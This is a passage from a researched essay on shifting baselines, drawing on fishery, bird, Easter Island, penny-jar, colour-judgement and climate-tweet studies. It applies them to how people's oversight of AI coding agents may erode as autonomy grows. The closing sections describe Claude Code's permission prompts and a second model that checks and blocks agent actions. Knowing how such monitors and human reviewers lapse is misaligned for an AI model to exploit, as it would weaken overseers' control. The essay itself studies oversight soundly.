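|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire birds | Yes, from bird counts | Yes, by age and in some people's own recall | Both kinds of amnesia |
| Gulf of California fishers | Yes, though less precise than the bird counts | Yes, by generation | Generational amnesia |
| Key West trophies | Yes, from photographs | Not measured | A large change; the shifted baseline is an inference |

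The Gulf of California study passes, with some reservations. Soga and Gaston report that fishery resources in the upper Gulf declined by 60 percent or more over fifty years. Sáenz-Arroyo and a partly different group of co-authors had also reviewed naturalists' observations and unpublished reports on the grouper. But there is no annual count for each species and site the fishers named, so nobody can check their lists item by item.

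Fisheries research on shifting baselines is especially prone to circular reasoning because in many places fishers' memories are the best record of what the sea used to contain. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reconstructed past abundance from interviews using fuzzy logic, which converts vague answers such as "plenty" or "few" into graded numbers. Older fishers tended to report a larger relative decline since 1970 than younger ones. If the interviews were the only evidence, researchers would have to use the same answers to show both that the fish had declined and that young fishers underestimated the decline. The method avoids this problem only where researchers can check the reconstructed history against known trends.

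### Whether the old remember correctly

Even if nothing in the sea had changed, older fishers might say that the fishing used to be better, because people tend to remember good days and forget dull ones. In Imperial College London's announcement of the Yorkshire study, *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, one of the researchers warned that time can warp individual and collective memories. She concluded that no recollection can replace long-term independent monitoring.

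Comparing best-ever catches introduces another bias, because people who have fished for longer have had more chances of an exceptional day. If every fisher's daily catch followed the same exponential distribution, with many poor days and a few very good ones, the best of 10,000 days would on average be only about 30 percent larger than the best of 1,000, far short of a factor of 25. The difference would be greater if very large catches were more common than this distribution implies, as they might be with fish that gather in large groups to spawn. Better engines and nets should have favoured younger fishers.

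Interviewers can also talk only to the people who are still there. A man who caught little in 1970 probably found other work, so the old fishers in a port today may be the most skilled of their generation, with larger record catches than their peers had. But if the men who depended on the worst-hit species left when it disappeared, the ones who stayed would understate the loss. A single survey can't separate these effects from the effect of age, so it would help to interview the same people again twenty years later. A quicker check would be to ask retired Key West captains to estimate the size of the fish they used to hang up, and then measure the fish in the photographs.

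None of this looks large enough to explain away the Mexican result. Exaggeration could inflate the old fishers' lists, but it can't explain why few young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common there, when other evidence shows that they had been. The direction of the gap between old and young fishers is therefore more certain than its size.

### Evidence from other places

Most of the evidence in Soga and Gaston's 2018 overview came from fisheries, but the overview also covered other changes. In the Bolivian Amazon, younger people perceived fewer local extinctions of trees and fish than older people did. Younger people on Alaska's Seward Peninsula were less aware of changes in the supply and quality of local water. Soga and Gaston searched broadly but not systematically, because researchers in different fields used too many names for the subject. Studies that found no age gap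 may therefore have been harder to find, if anyone published them.

Soga and Gaston trace the syndrome to three causes: missing historical data, people's loss of contact with nature, and their loss of familiarity with it. Most European schemes for monitoring wildlife, for instance, began late in the twentieth century, after human pressures had passed half of their present level. They concede that even very good evidence of past conditions hasn't always convinced people, so better records don't guarantee a better baseline.

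One of their examples involves an increase. In north-central Arizona, people had suppressed fires for a century and the pine forests had grown unusually dense. Foresters wanted to thin them, but a survey found that residents who lived near the trees were less likely to agree. The survey's researchers inferred that these residents were used to dense forest and had trouble seeing a heavily thinned one as healthy. This example is closer to the AI case than the fish are, since AI autonomy also grows. But living nearby also gives people other reasons to object, such as smoke, noise and the effect on their view.

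By 2024, Soga and Gaston had carried out the systematic review that had been missing. They describe the syndrome as widespread across cultures, economies and kinds of environment, and report that younger people tend to hold lower baselines for climate, natural resources, biodiversity and pollution. They rarely found an upward shift among the young.

That asymmetry has two possible explanations. Most of the places that researchers study are getting worse, so a baseline based on recent experience will usually be lower. But older people might idealise the past wherever they live. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations in places where nature has recovered. If a bay has more seals now than it did fifty years ago, old people with accurate memories will remember fewer seals than the young have grown up with. If they remember more, their memories are wrong. Such places exist, and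 conservationists call the upward version "lifting baselines", but researchers have understandably studied them less, since the field began with the loss of fish.

The 73 case studies also aren't a random sample of humanity. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (2025) notes that the literature still concentrates on people who use natural resources. These people have more reason than most to track changes in those resources. A city dweller who never fishes may have a lower baseline or no baseline at all, and it would be hard to tell which from a questionnaire.

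Researchers have studied how the syndrome affects decisions much less than how it affects perceptions. In 2018, Soga and Gaston knew of no quantitative analysis of its effect on policy, although many people had assumed that it makes managers less ambitious. They also said that researchers knew very little about the proposed feedback loop, in which tolerance leads to further damage, which leads to more tolerance. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), which Papworth co-authored, used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species to study how lost baselines affect the public's view of which species need conservation. It describes itself as the first empirical study of that question, but it covered opinions about conservation, not decisions.

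### The last palm

The field studies concern depleted fisheries and declining birds. Writers who argue that creeping normality can ruin a whole society usually cite Easter Island, which its people call Rapa Nui, in the Pacific about 3,500 kilometres west of Chile. The island had a forest of large palms when Polynesian settlers arrived, but it was almost treeless when the Dutch navigator Jacob Roggeveen landed in 1722 and found hundreds of huge stone statues.

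In Diamond's telling, the islanders felled the forest for gardens, fuel, canoes and the timber they needed to move the statues. This led to soil erosion, hunger, warfare and a population collapse, all before Europeans came. His students at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked how people could do something so obviously disastrous. Diamond asked what the islander who cut down the last palm said as he did it, and suggested "Jobs, not trees!" among other modern excuses.

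His serious answer was that there was probably no such moment. The forest shrank over many generations, and saplings grew on abandoned gardens while people cleared trees elsewhere, so the change from one year to the next was almost undetectable. Only the oldest islanders could have compared the landscape with the one they knew as children, and their own children could hardly have imagined the tall forest they described. By the time somebody cut the last small palm, palms had long since stopped mattering to the economy, and nobody noticed.

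This answer combines the two mechanisms that the rest of the literature treats separately. The regrowing saplings add noise that hides the trend, and the children who can't picture the forest have generational amnesia. The arithmetic is plausible. If the forest shrank evenly over four hundred years, each twenty-five-year generation would have lost about 6 percent of the original cover.

Diamond treated creeping normality as only part of the explanation. *Collapse* divides failed group decisions into four stages: a society may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and fail. Creeping normality is one of several reasons for the second failure. Easter Island also illustrates the third, because chiefs competed for status by putting up larger statues, which gave them an interest in continuing to cut timber. In a 1995 essay for *Discover*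 magazine, Diamond imagined that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs would have overruled anyone who gave a warning. If anyone did give one, at least some islanders had noticed the problem.

Under Papworth's test, Diamond's account has a weakness separate from the archaeology, because his claims about what the islanders perceived were always conjecture. Everyone agrees that the forest disappeared, and pollen in the island's lake sediments confirms it. But there is no record of what the islanders thought about it at the time. Nobody has deciphered the island's script, and visitors wrote down most of its oral traditions after the disasters of the 1860s had killed or removed most of the people who knew them.

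### Rats, gardens and genomes

The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have disputed most of the rest. In 2006 they published radiocarbon dates from Anakena, the island's main sandy beach, that put the first settlement at around 1200, several centuries later than Diamond's date. By this chronology, trees began to disappear almost as soon as people landed, so there was no long period in which people lived in balance with the forest.

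The settlers had also brought the Polynesian rat. Hunt argued that rats, with abundant food and few predators, could have multiplied into the millions within decades and eaten the palm nuts before the nuts could sprout. The standing palms would have aged and died without replacement, while people cleared land with fire and axes. He and Lipo do not regard the outcome as a catastrophe. The islanders turned open land into gardens and covered many of them with broken rock, which shelters plants from the wind, holds moisture and releases nutrients. In their account, the population crashed only after Europeans arrived with diseases. Peruvian slavers carried off about 1,500 people in 1862 and 1863. By the 1870s, only 111 people remained on the island.

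If rats did much of the damage, the change might have been even harder to see than Diamond supposed, because a palm grove without seedlings can look healthy for decades. But the cause would then have been invisible, like the loss of soil nutrients that Diamond lists, and an islander who remembered the old forest perfectly could have missed it as easily as anyone else.

Two studies from 2024 tested whether the population collapsed before Europeans arrived in 1722. In one, Dylan Davis and colleagues, including Hunt and Lipo, trained a computer model to recognise rock gardens in shortwave infrared satellite images, which help to distinguish the gardens from natural rock. They found about 0.76 square kilometres of gardens. Earlier estimates had ranged from 4.3 to 21.1 square kilometres, and some researchers had used the larger areas to argue that the island could feed as many as 17,000 people.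 The new area suggested a population of about 3,000, close to the number early European visitors reported. If the population was never much larger than that, there was no great crash before 1722. The estimate depends on how well the model detects old gardens, and on how much food people got from unmulched fields and the sea.

Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950 and whose remains were in a museum in Paris. A population that shrinks sharply loses genetic diversity, and the survivors' descendants carry longer stretches of identical DNA. The researchers found signs of a small founding group followed by steady growth until the 1860s, but no sign of a severe collapse in the 1600s. Fifteen genomes can't rule out a smaller or shorter decline, but they are strong evidence against the near-destruction of a society of 15,000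 or more, a size that Diamond had thought plausible. The team worked independently of Hunt and Lipo, so the result doesn't depend on their view of the island.

### Diamond's replies

Diamond answered the rat theory in *Science* in 2007 and again in 2011, in an exchange on the environmental writer Mark Lynas's website. He pointed out that Polynesian rats had reached many other Pacific islands that kept their forests, and that people had left direct signs of cutting and burning on Easter Island. The soil scientists Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork support him on the loss of the forest. They found charred palm stumps over wide areas and reported that rats had gnawed only a small share of the recovered nuts. Diamond had also stressed, in *Collapse* and in research with the archaeologist Barry Rolett, that the islanders weren't unusually foolish. Their island was dry, cool and remote, with little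 of the volcanic ash and dust that renew soils elsewhere, so its trees grew back slowly.

These are good arguments about the trees. People and rats may well have destroyed the forest together, and the burnt stumps are evidence against critics of Diamond who blame rats alone. But his replies came years before the 2024 studies and don't answer them. A society can cut down its forest without starving, and the evidence for mass starvation was always weaker than the evidence for deforestation. Part of the evidence for starvation was the many sharp obsidian tools on the island, which Diamond took for spear points from wars. Lipo and colleagues measured hundreds of them in 2016 and concluded that their shapes suited general cutting and scraping better than stabbing.

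Easter Island is the best-known example of creeping normality. A slow change certainly happened there, but nobody knows whether the islanders noticed it. They may even have noticed it and adapted well. On present evidence, the disaster that the change supposedly caused probably did not happen before outsiders arrived.

The findings about fishers and village birdwatchers don't depend on what happened on Easter Island. Neither does Diamond's general point that a noisy trend is hard to perceive, which is a matter of statistics. But the story's ending, in which a society adjusts its sense of normal step by step until it destroys itself, has to be dropped. No study discussed here measures such a case. To measure one, researchers would need an independent record of the decline, contemporary evidence of what people took for normal, and some reason to think they would have acted differently with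 an accurate baseline. For past societies, the evidence of what people took for normal is usually the hardest to get.

### What carries over to AI

Writers who worry about AI can reasonably borrow the finding that a reference point can disappear while people who remember it are still alive. In the Gulf of California, the gap between older and younger fishers opened within one working lifetime, even though the younger ones could have asked the older ones. Someone who starts work with AI agents this year could plausibly have little idea of what engineers checked by hand in 2023, even if a colleague sitting nearby used to do the checking.

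People writing about AI autonomy can't take an estimate of harm from these cases. As late as 2018, researchers had not measured whether lost baselines led to worse decisions in fisheries policy, and Easter Island no longer serves as evidence for that link.

The fishing studies also contain a result that counts against the AI argument. AI has changed so fast that most people could miss the size of the change only by forgetting what they themselves had experienced. But old fishers could still list, decades later, the species and sites that had gone, and describe their best day for grouper. Some no doubt exaggerated, but people who exaggerate how good the fishing used to be have not forgotten that it was once better. A record catch is easier to remember than a permission setting, however, and the Yorkshire villagers, who had no livelihood at stake, did show some personal amnesia.

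## Experiments on gradual and sudden change

Experimenters can test whether the speed of a change matters by bringing two groups to the same end point, one in small steps and the other in a single jump, and comparing their responses. Field studies can't separate the effect of slowness from the effects of everything else that happens over forty years. Physiologists studied gradual change in frogs long before psychologists compared gradual and sudden change in people.

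### What the frogs did

In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was searching for the location of the soul, put frogs in water and slowly heated it. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was, but an intact frog tried to escape once the water reached 25°C. In 1872 Heinzmann reported that even an intact frog would stay if the water warmed slowly enough, and Fratscher reported the same in 1875.

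The American biologist William Thompson Sedgwick suggested in 1888 that the speed of heating explained the disagreement. Goltz had warmed his water by nearly 4 degrees a minute, while Heinzmann had warmed his by less than 0.2 degrees a minute, or about 16 degrees in an hour and a half.

Modern biologists say that an intact frog gets out if it can. According to Gizmodo's *Frogs are not okay with being slowly boiled alive*, Victor Hutchison of the University of Oklahoma warmed frogs gradually, stopping well short of boiling, and they jumped out when the water became too warm for them. The usual procedure in his field heats the water by about one degree a minute, roughly six times Heinzmann's rate, so results from it don't strictly refute the older finding. Nobody has tested the other half of the fable, but biologists expect that a frog dropped into boiling water would die rather than leap out.

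None of this is evidence about people. Even if Heinzmann was right about his frogs, we can't infer from that whether an engineer will notice that her coding agent has stopped asking for permission.

### A jar of pennies

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, gave 76 people, mostly students, a job like an auditor's. In each of 16 rounds, a participant saw a photograph of a jar of pennies with an estimate of the pennies' value underneath. To accept the estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent.

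The jar always held about $10. For the abrupt group, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the gradual group, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates.

| Round | Money in the jar | Estimate, gradual group | Estimate, abrupt group | Approved, gradual group | Approved, abrupt group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
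| 1 | $10.01 | $10.01 | $10.01 | | |
| 5 | $9.98 | $11.58 | $9.98 | | |
| 10 | $9.99 | $13.59 | $9.99 | | |
| 11 | $10.02 | $14.02 | $14.02 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | $10.01 | $14.01 | $14.01 | 61% | 24% |
| 16 | $10.03 | $14.03 | $14.03 | 61% | 37% |

Over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52 percent of the estimates and the abrupt group 24 percent. Both groups judged the same inflated figure and differed only in what they had seen beforehand. Of the experiments described here, this one has the design closest to premise 2 of the argument about AI, that people judge each step against the recent state.

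The gradual group's approvals more than doubled between rounds 11 and 12, although the estimate fell by a cent, which fits that explanation badly. For this group, round 11 was just another 40-cent step. Gino and Bazerman suggest that participants may have become less sensitive as the violations repeated, but the gradual group had already seen seven estimates outside the 10 percent limit. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in that round's photograph.

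Approvers also had a financial reason to accept estimates outside the limit. An approver earned 4 percent of every estimate she accepted. A computer checked one approval in ten and fined her $5 if the estimate was outside the limit. Accepting a $14 estimate outside the limit therefore earned her 56 cents and cost her an average of 50 cents in fines, so she gained about 6 cents on average by signing a statement she knew to be false.

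Gino and Bazerman varied the approvers' pay to measure its effect. When approvers received a fixed fee whatever they decided, the gradual group accepted 31 percent of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 16 percent. When approvers earned a dollar for each correct judgement, the figures fell to 19 percent and 3 percent. A gap remained, but most people in both groups could recognise a false estimate when they were paid for accuracy.

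In another version, participants stopped approving after round 12 and estimated the money in the jar themselves. The gradual group's average estimate was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23, so the slow rise had apparently shifted the gradual group's beliefs a little. But a $14 estimate is within 10 percent of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73. If the gradual group's answers in round 13 followed a bell curve, about one person in five believed it held that much, although 59 percent had approved a $14 estimate in the round before.

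If we take this at face value, many of these people accepted a figure they didn't believe. Gino and Bazerman argue that part of the effect happened without people's awareness. The gradual group spent less time on each decision (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and completed fewer word fragments with words such as "fraud". This evidence is indirect, and a person who has decided to take the money can also answer quickly.

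### What remains of the result

In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original results. He also said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

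The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page in FORRT's index of replication attempts lists one failed replication of the paper and no successful ones. The failed replication may be the one Bazerman joined.

In 2023 the research-integrity blog Data Colada alleged fraud in four other papers that Gino had co-authored, beginning with the post *Clusterfake*. Gino has denied falsifying data, and the allegations don't establish whether the penny-jar result is sound. The failed replication is reason enough to set that result aside, though it doesn't show that gradual change has no effect. Writers who cite the penny jar as laboratory proof of the boiling-frog effect are relying on a finding that one of its two authors has disowned.

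A separate study, *The Slippery Slope* (2015), examined people's own cheating. Big Think quotes its main figures. In the gradual group, the reward for cheating rose over three rounds of problems, from 25 cents a problem to $2.50. In that group, 50 percent cheated in the first round and 60 percent in the last. A comparison group had no opportunity to cheat until the last round, when only about 30 percent of them cheated.

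The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find justifications for what they are doing. Someone who justifies cheating knows, at some level, that she has cheated. The gradual group had also had two rounds to learn that nobody would stop them, while the others faced a large bribe with no experience of the rules. This confound also matters for AI. An engineer who has watched an agent work for a year without a disaster has formed a habit, but she also has evidence about the agent's safety, and that evidence might be good.

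### Dots, faces and research proposals

Firmer evidence comes from experiments that test whether people can hold a category fixed while the mix of examples changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed each participant 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue. For each dot, the participant pressed a key to say whether it was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. After 200 dots, that share began to fall for some participants, eventually to 6 percent.

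By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they had called not blue at the start. Participants whose mix stayed the same judged the dots almost identically at the beginning and the end. The shift still happened when the researchers warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency.

The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800 computer-generated faces, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, participants played members of an ethics board and ruled on 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

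These people became stricter as things improved, which is the opposite of complacency. If AI agents made mistakes less often and reviewers reacted in the same way, the reviewers would start to object to actions they used to allow.

The opposite case, in which the things that once caused concern become more common, is more relevant to AI autonomy. Levari and colleagues tested this in one experiment by increasing the share of blue dots, and people then counted fewer shades as blue. A reviewer who behaved in the same way would narrow her idea of a risky action as agents took more risky actions, and would stop flagging borderline ones. This would be a small-scale example of premise 2. But the paper's only evidence for the effect comes from dots, because the researchers did not test what happens when threatening faces or unethical proposals become more common.

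An abrupt change in the share of blue dots shifted the category just as a gradual one had. The shift therefore depended on the mix of examples people had seen recently, not on how slowly that mix changed. Something similar happens in the adaptive-baseline model, where a jump sets off an alarm but the baseline soon adjusts to the new level. If this carries over to AI, introducing a large increase in autonomy all at once would protect users only briefly.

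### When people learn that they were wrong

The first dot experiment had only 21 usable participants, although each made a thousand judgements. Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the procedure online with 51 participants in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). Without feedback, people again called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rarer. When people learned after each dot whether they had been right, the shift reversed and they called fewer dots blue.

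The reversal explains why, in earlier research on airport baggage screening, people who searched simulated X-ray images for guns and knives missed far more of them when only 2 percent of bags contained one than when half did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback may notice only that they keep answering no, and begin to answer yes more often, while people with feedback learn that their mistakes are mostly false alarms, so they answer yes less often.

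Psychologists describe such shifts with two numbers. Let H be the share of real faults that a reviewer flags, and F the share of harmless actions that she flags by mistake. Let z convert a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well she can tell faults from harmless actions, and c measures how much evidence she requires before she flags anything. Suppose she flags 84 percent of faults and 16 percent of harmless actions. Her d′ is about 2 and her c is 0. A year later she flags 69 percent of faults and 7 percent of harmless actions. Her d′ is still about 2, but her c has risen to about 0.5. She can still tell faults from harmless actions as well as before, but she now misses 31 percent of faults instead of 16 percent because she requires more evidence to flag them.

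Lyu and colleagues found this pattern in the dot task. Feedback moved c in one direction and its absence moved it in the other, while d′ stayed largely unchanged. An employer who tested only whether reviewers could still tell a bad action from a good one would miss this kind of shift.

Whether a person reviewing an AI agent gets feedback depends on the work. A programmer who runs automated tests on each change often learns within minutes whether it was faulty, while someone who lets an agent send emails may never hear about the bad ones. Based on the laboratory results, we would expect the programmer to miss more faults as faults become rarer, and the person with the emails to become more suspicious. Neither experiment in the paper combined feedback with a rising share of targets, so we can't infer from them how a reviewer who gets feedback would respond to an agent that takes more and more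 risks.

The effect of feedback also lasted for a while after the feedback ended. In a version with rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, people who had just completed the feedback trials kept their stricter criterion and didn't show the shift that Levari and colleagues had found.

### Two billion tweets

The dot and penny experiments took at most a few hours. For a baseline that moves over years, the best evidence comes from what people post about the weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich, Lehner et al., 2019) examines how often Americans mentioned the weather on Twitter. The sample was 2.18 billion geolocated posts from March 2014 to November 2016, according to UC Davis, Frances Moore's university.

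People tweeted about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and the time of year, such as in a very warm March. The researchers compared counties whose temperatures for a given week had drifted from their older average by different amounts. After several hot Marches, people in a county stopped remarking on the heat, because they judged it against the weather of roughly the previous two to eight years rather than the long-run average.

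Global warming is hard to notice against a baseline that recent. Suppose a region warms by 0.3 degrees a decade and its people compare each March with the Marches of five years ago. Warming adds only 0.15 degrees over that time, too little to notice among ordinary swings of several degrees. Moore and colleagues used climate projections to estimate that temperatures measured against this moving baseline would not be clearly distinguishable from normal at any point this century, despite a large absolute rise.

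If AI capabilities double every four months, as in the earlier examples, people with the same baseline would notice almost all of the growth. To overlook growth that fast, they would have to get used to new capabilities within months.

People might adapt to growing AI autonomy faster than to a warming climate, because they can experience it more often. A person experiences only five warm Marches in five years, whereas a programmer may see her agent finish fifty jobs in a week. In the dot experiments, people adjusted within a few hundred examples. If adaptation depends on the number of experiences rather than elapsed time, heavy users of AI agents could adapt very quickly. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies compared the two.

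Moore and colleagues also used software to score the tweets' emotional tone and found that extreme temperatures kept making posts more negative even after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. They concluded that people had come to treat the conditions as socially normal without adapting to them. This suggests that people can stop talking about a change without consenting to it.

These people don't fit neatly into any of the three groups introduced earlier. They hadn't gained warranted trust in the weather, they didn't seem content with it, and the researchers didn't show that they had forgotten anything. People tweet to tell others something, so someone who remembers the cool Marches of the 1990s may still think that a fifth warm one isn't news. A fall in complaints about an AI agent would be just as hard to interpret.

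### Did the lake freeze?

Unlike people in the weather study, participants in an experiment by Liu, Dubey and colleagues (2025) could see the whole record. Some saw a town's winter temperatures year by year, and others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The two datasets reflected equivalent warming and differed only in form.

Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake's freezing record rated the effect of climate change on the town 0.4 standard deviations higher than those who saw the temperature record. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the middle person in the lake group would have given a higher rating than about two-thirds of the temperature group. The researchers concluded from computer models of people's judgements, and from further experiments, that a yes-or-no record creates an illusion of a sudden shift.

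A hypothetical lake shows where that impression comes from. Suppose the lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature falls below −1°C. Winters initially average −4°C and warm by 0.04 degrees a year, with individual winters varying around this trend by a standard deviation of 1 degree. At first, the lake fails to freeze about once in 700 years. After fifty years it fails to freeze in 16 percent of winters, after seventy-five years in half of them, and after a hundred years in 84 percent. The warming trend is steady, but the lake freezes almost every winter for decades and then, within two generations, stops freezing in most winters.

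A company could record its use of AI agents in the same way. A chart of the average number of actions between human checks might rise slowly for years without anyone remarking on it. A yes-or-no record of whether a person had read each software release before it went out would be harder to overlook once the entries began to change from yes to no.

The method shows people nothing until the trend gets near the threshold, and whoever picks the threshold largely decides when they become alarmed. Liu and colleagues also measured how serious the change seemed, but didn't measure whether people judged it correctly or acted on it. If a slow trend is harmless, making it look sudden would mislead people.

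Their result also complicates a test proposed earlier, in which researchers would show people an accurate record of the past and see whether they react. The temperature group had an accurate record and reacted less than the lake group. If managers did not react to a smooth curve of growing autonomy, they might be trapped by competition or have good reason for trust, but they might also have reacted more to a different chart of the same change.

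### How far the results reach

The studies differ so much in what people stood to lose, and in what the researchers measured, that their effects can't be added together.

| Study | Stakes | Duration | Could people look back? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gino and Bazerman | Up to $25 | 16 rounds in one session | Only from memory | Approval, plus beliefs in one version |
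| Levari and colleagues | Little or none | Hundreds of judgements | Only from memory | Where people drew the line |
| Moore and colleagues | Real heat and cold | Years | Yes, but few had reason to | Public remarks and their tone |
| Liu and colleagues | None | One sitting | Yes, the full record was on screen | Perceived impact |

Premise 1, that AI autonomy grows in small steps, is a claim about AI, so experiments on people can't test it. Premise 2 has reasonable support from the dot and tweet studies, which indicate that people judge by what they have encountered recently. The penny jar study doesn't support it until someone replicates the result.

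Premise 3 is that people forget the older state or stop using it, and the evidence bears only on whether they stop using it. Moore and colleagues found that people's remarks no longer reflected the older weather. None of these researchers asked people to describe the earlier state and then checked their answers, so none demonstrated forgetting. Levari and colleagues also did not report whether people knew that their idea of blue had changed. Premise 4 is that no fixed measure restores the older state. The lake experiment is relevant here because it suggests that the same history can affect people more or less depending on how someone graphs it.

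None of these participants supervised an AI agent, though a separate experiment on permission prompts comes closer. A direct test would give two groups of employees the same agent for six months. One group's agent would gain permissions week by week, and the other's would gain them all on a single day. At the end, the researchers would check everyone's memory of the original permissions against the logs and offer to restore the old settings.

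## AI users: usage logs and a test of approval prompts

None of the researchers described so far followed people as they handed more and more work to an AI agent. Companies that sell agents can do this because their software logs what users allow. During 2026, Anthropic published a series of reports and announcements about its programming agent, Claude Code, while it was changing how the product asks for permission. The series covers what users did and what the company decided based on that, though Anthropic chose which figures to release.

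### How a coding agent asks for permission

A programmer types a request, such as "fix the failing test". The AI model writes out one action at a time, such as a command to run or an edit to a file, and the Claude Code program determines whether to carry it out. In the ask-first mode, the program carries out harmless actions, such as reading project files, straight away. Before most other actions, it displays the action and waits for the programmer, who can allow it once, allow it and turn off prompts for actions of that kind, or refuse. The model then receives the result and writes its next action.

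Anthropic says these prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Many users reduce that number with standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and nearly all of them had written very broad ones. Five percent of active users allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic's approval rates therefore cover only the prompts that users hadn't already turned off.

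### More freedom with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, ran about 20 percent of sessions with full automatic approval. The share rose gradually with experience, to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily. It also notes that the product asked for approval by default, so some users may only have been slow to change a setting they never liked.

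People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The curve covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the report came out on 18 February, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. If cautious people used the product less or gave it up, the curve would rise even if no individual had changed. Following only the heavy users from their first session onwards would show whether individuals changed.

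Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The increase is consistent with users switching from approving actions to watching the agent work. But beginners in the ask-first mode have little need to interrupt, because they can redirect the agent at the next prompt, so the two figures partly measure different things.

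People's reasons for interrupting weaken the case a little further. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent happened because people had enough help to continue on their own. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons. Interruptions are good evidence that people are watching, but they seem to watch mostly to get the job done.

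The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January. The rise was smooth across new model releases, as premise 1 of the argument about AI, growth in small steps, would lead us to expect. It partly reversed after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were back from their holidays. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

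That median can stay steady even if every existing user is letting the agent run for longer, because a fast-growing product keeps adding cautious new users who bring the median down.

The report's best evidence that trust was warranted comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic used Claude to judge how hard each task was and whether it succeeded. An agent can also complete a task and still delete something it shouldn't have along the way.

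Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. As Anthropic says, approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps. But if people checked more when mistakes were more likely, we would expect them to be more involved in the complex tasks.

### From an option to the default

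Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated checking on 24 March. A second AI model reviews the agent's proposed actions. It receives the user's messages but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

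The announcement called the existing ask-first default "purposefully conservative" and left it in place. Within nine months, automated checking had replaced it nearly everywhere.

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Automated checking arrives as an optional preview on the Team plan |
| May | Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan can use it |
| Early July | The ask-first mode, until then named "default", becomes "Manual" |
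| 10 July | Automated checking is generally available |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in it |
| Late October | New sessions in most other Claude apps on those plans start in it |
| By late November | Terminal and code-editor sessions start in it on every plan and through every cloud provider |

Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) records the May step, and Anthropic listed the name change in its July release notes. The last row comes from *permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's product documentation, and was still accurate in early December. The exceptions are organisations with a configuration for US health-privacy law and unattended scripted runs, which start in Manual. Other users can switch back to Manual with a keystroke unless an administrator prevents it.

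The August change was a large step. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Anthropic announced the date a week ahead, showed a notice in the first session that started in the new mode, and asked some people who had chosen another setting whether they wanted to change it. A user who had approved every action until 13 August could easily have noticed the change.

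She may not have made a decision, however. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, recalls that he switched to automated checking in June, knowing what it did and ready to take the blame. He points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. The logs will now be less useful as evidence of what users want, because they will record a large increase in autonomy that many users noticed but did not choose.

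The renaming in July may matter more for newcomers. Someone who installs Claude Code in December finds a mode named "Manual" and can't tell from the name that everybody used to start there. The old name remains only in the settings files, where the value for Manual is still "default". Generational amnesia could begin this way in a software product, although nobody has yet asked new users what they think the normal setting used to be.

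Smaller changes arrive every few days. Anthropic's (2026) change log for late October and early November includes an increase from 10 to 20 in the number of messages that one desktop session can send to a user's other sessions before it waits for the user to type again. Other changes in the log reduce the agent's autonomy, such as a new prompt before it edits the local copy of an organisation's centrally managed settings. Probably few users keep track of how these changes add up.

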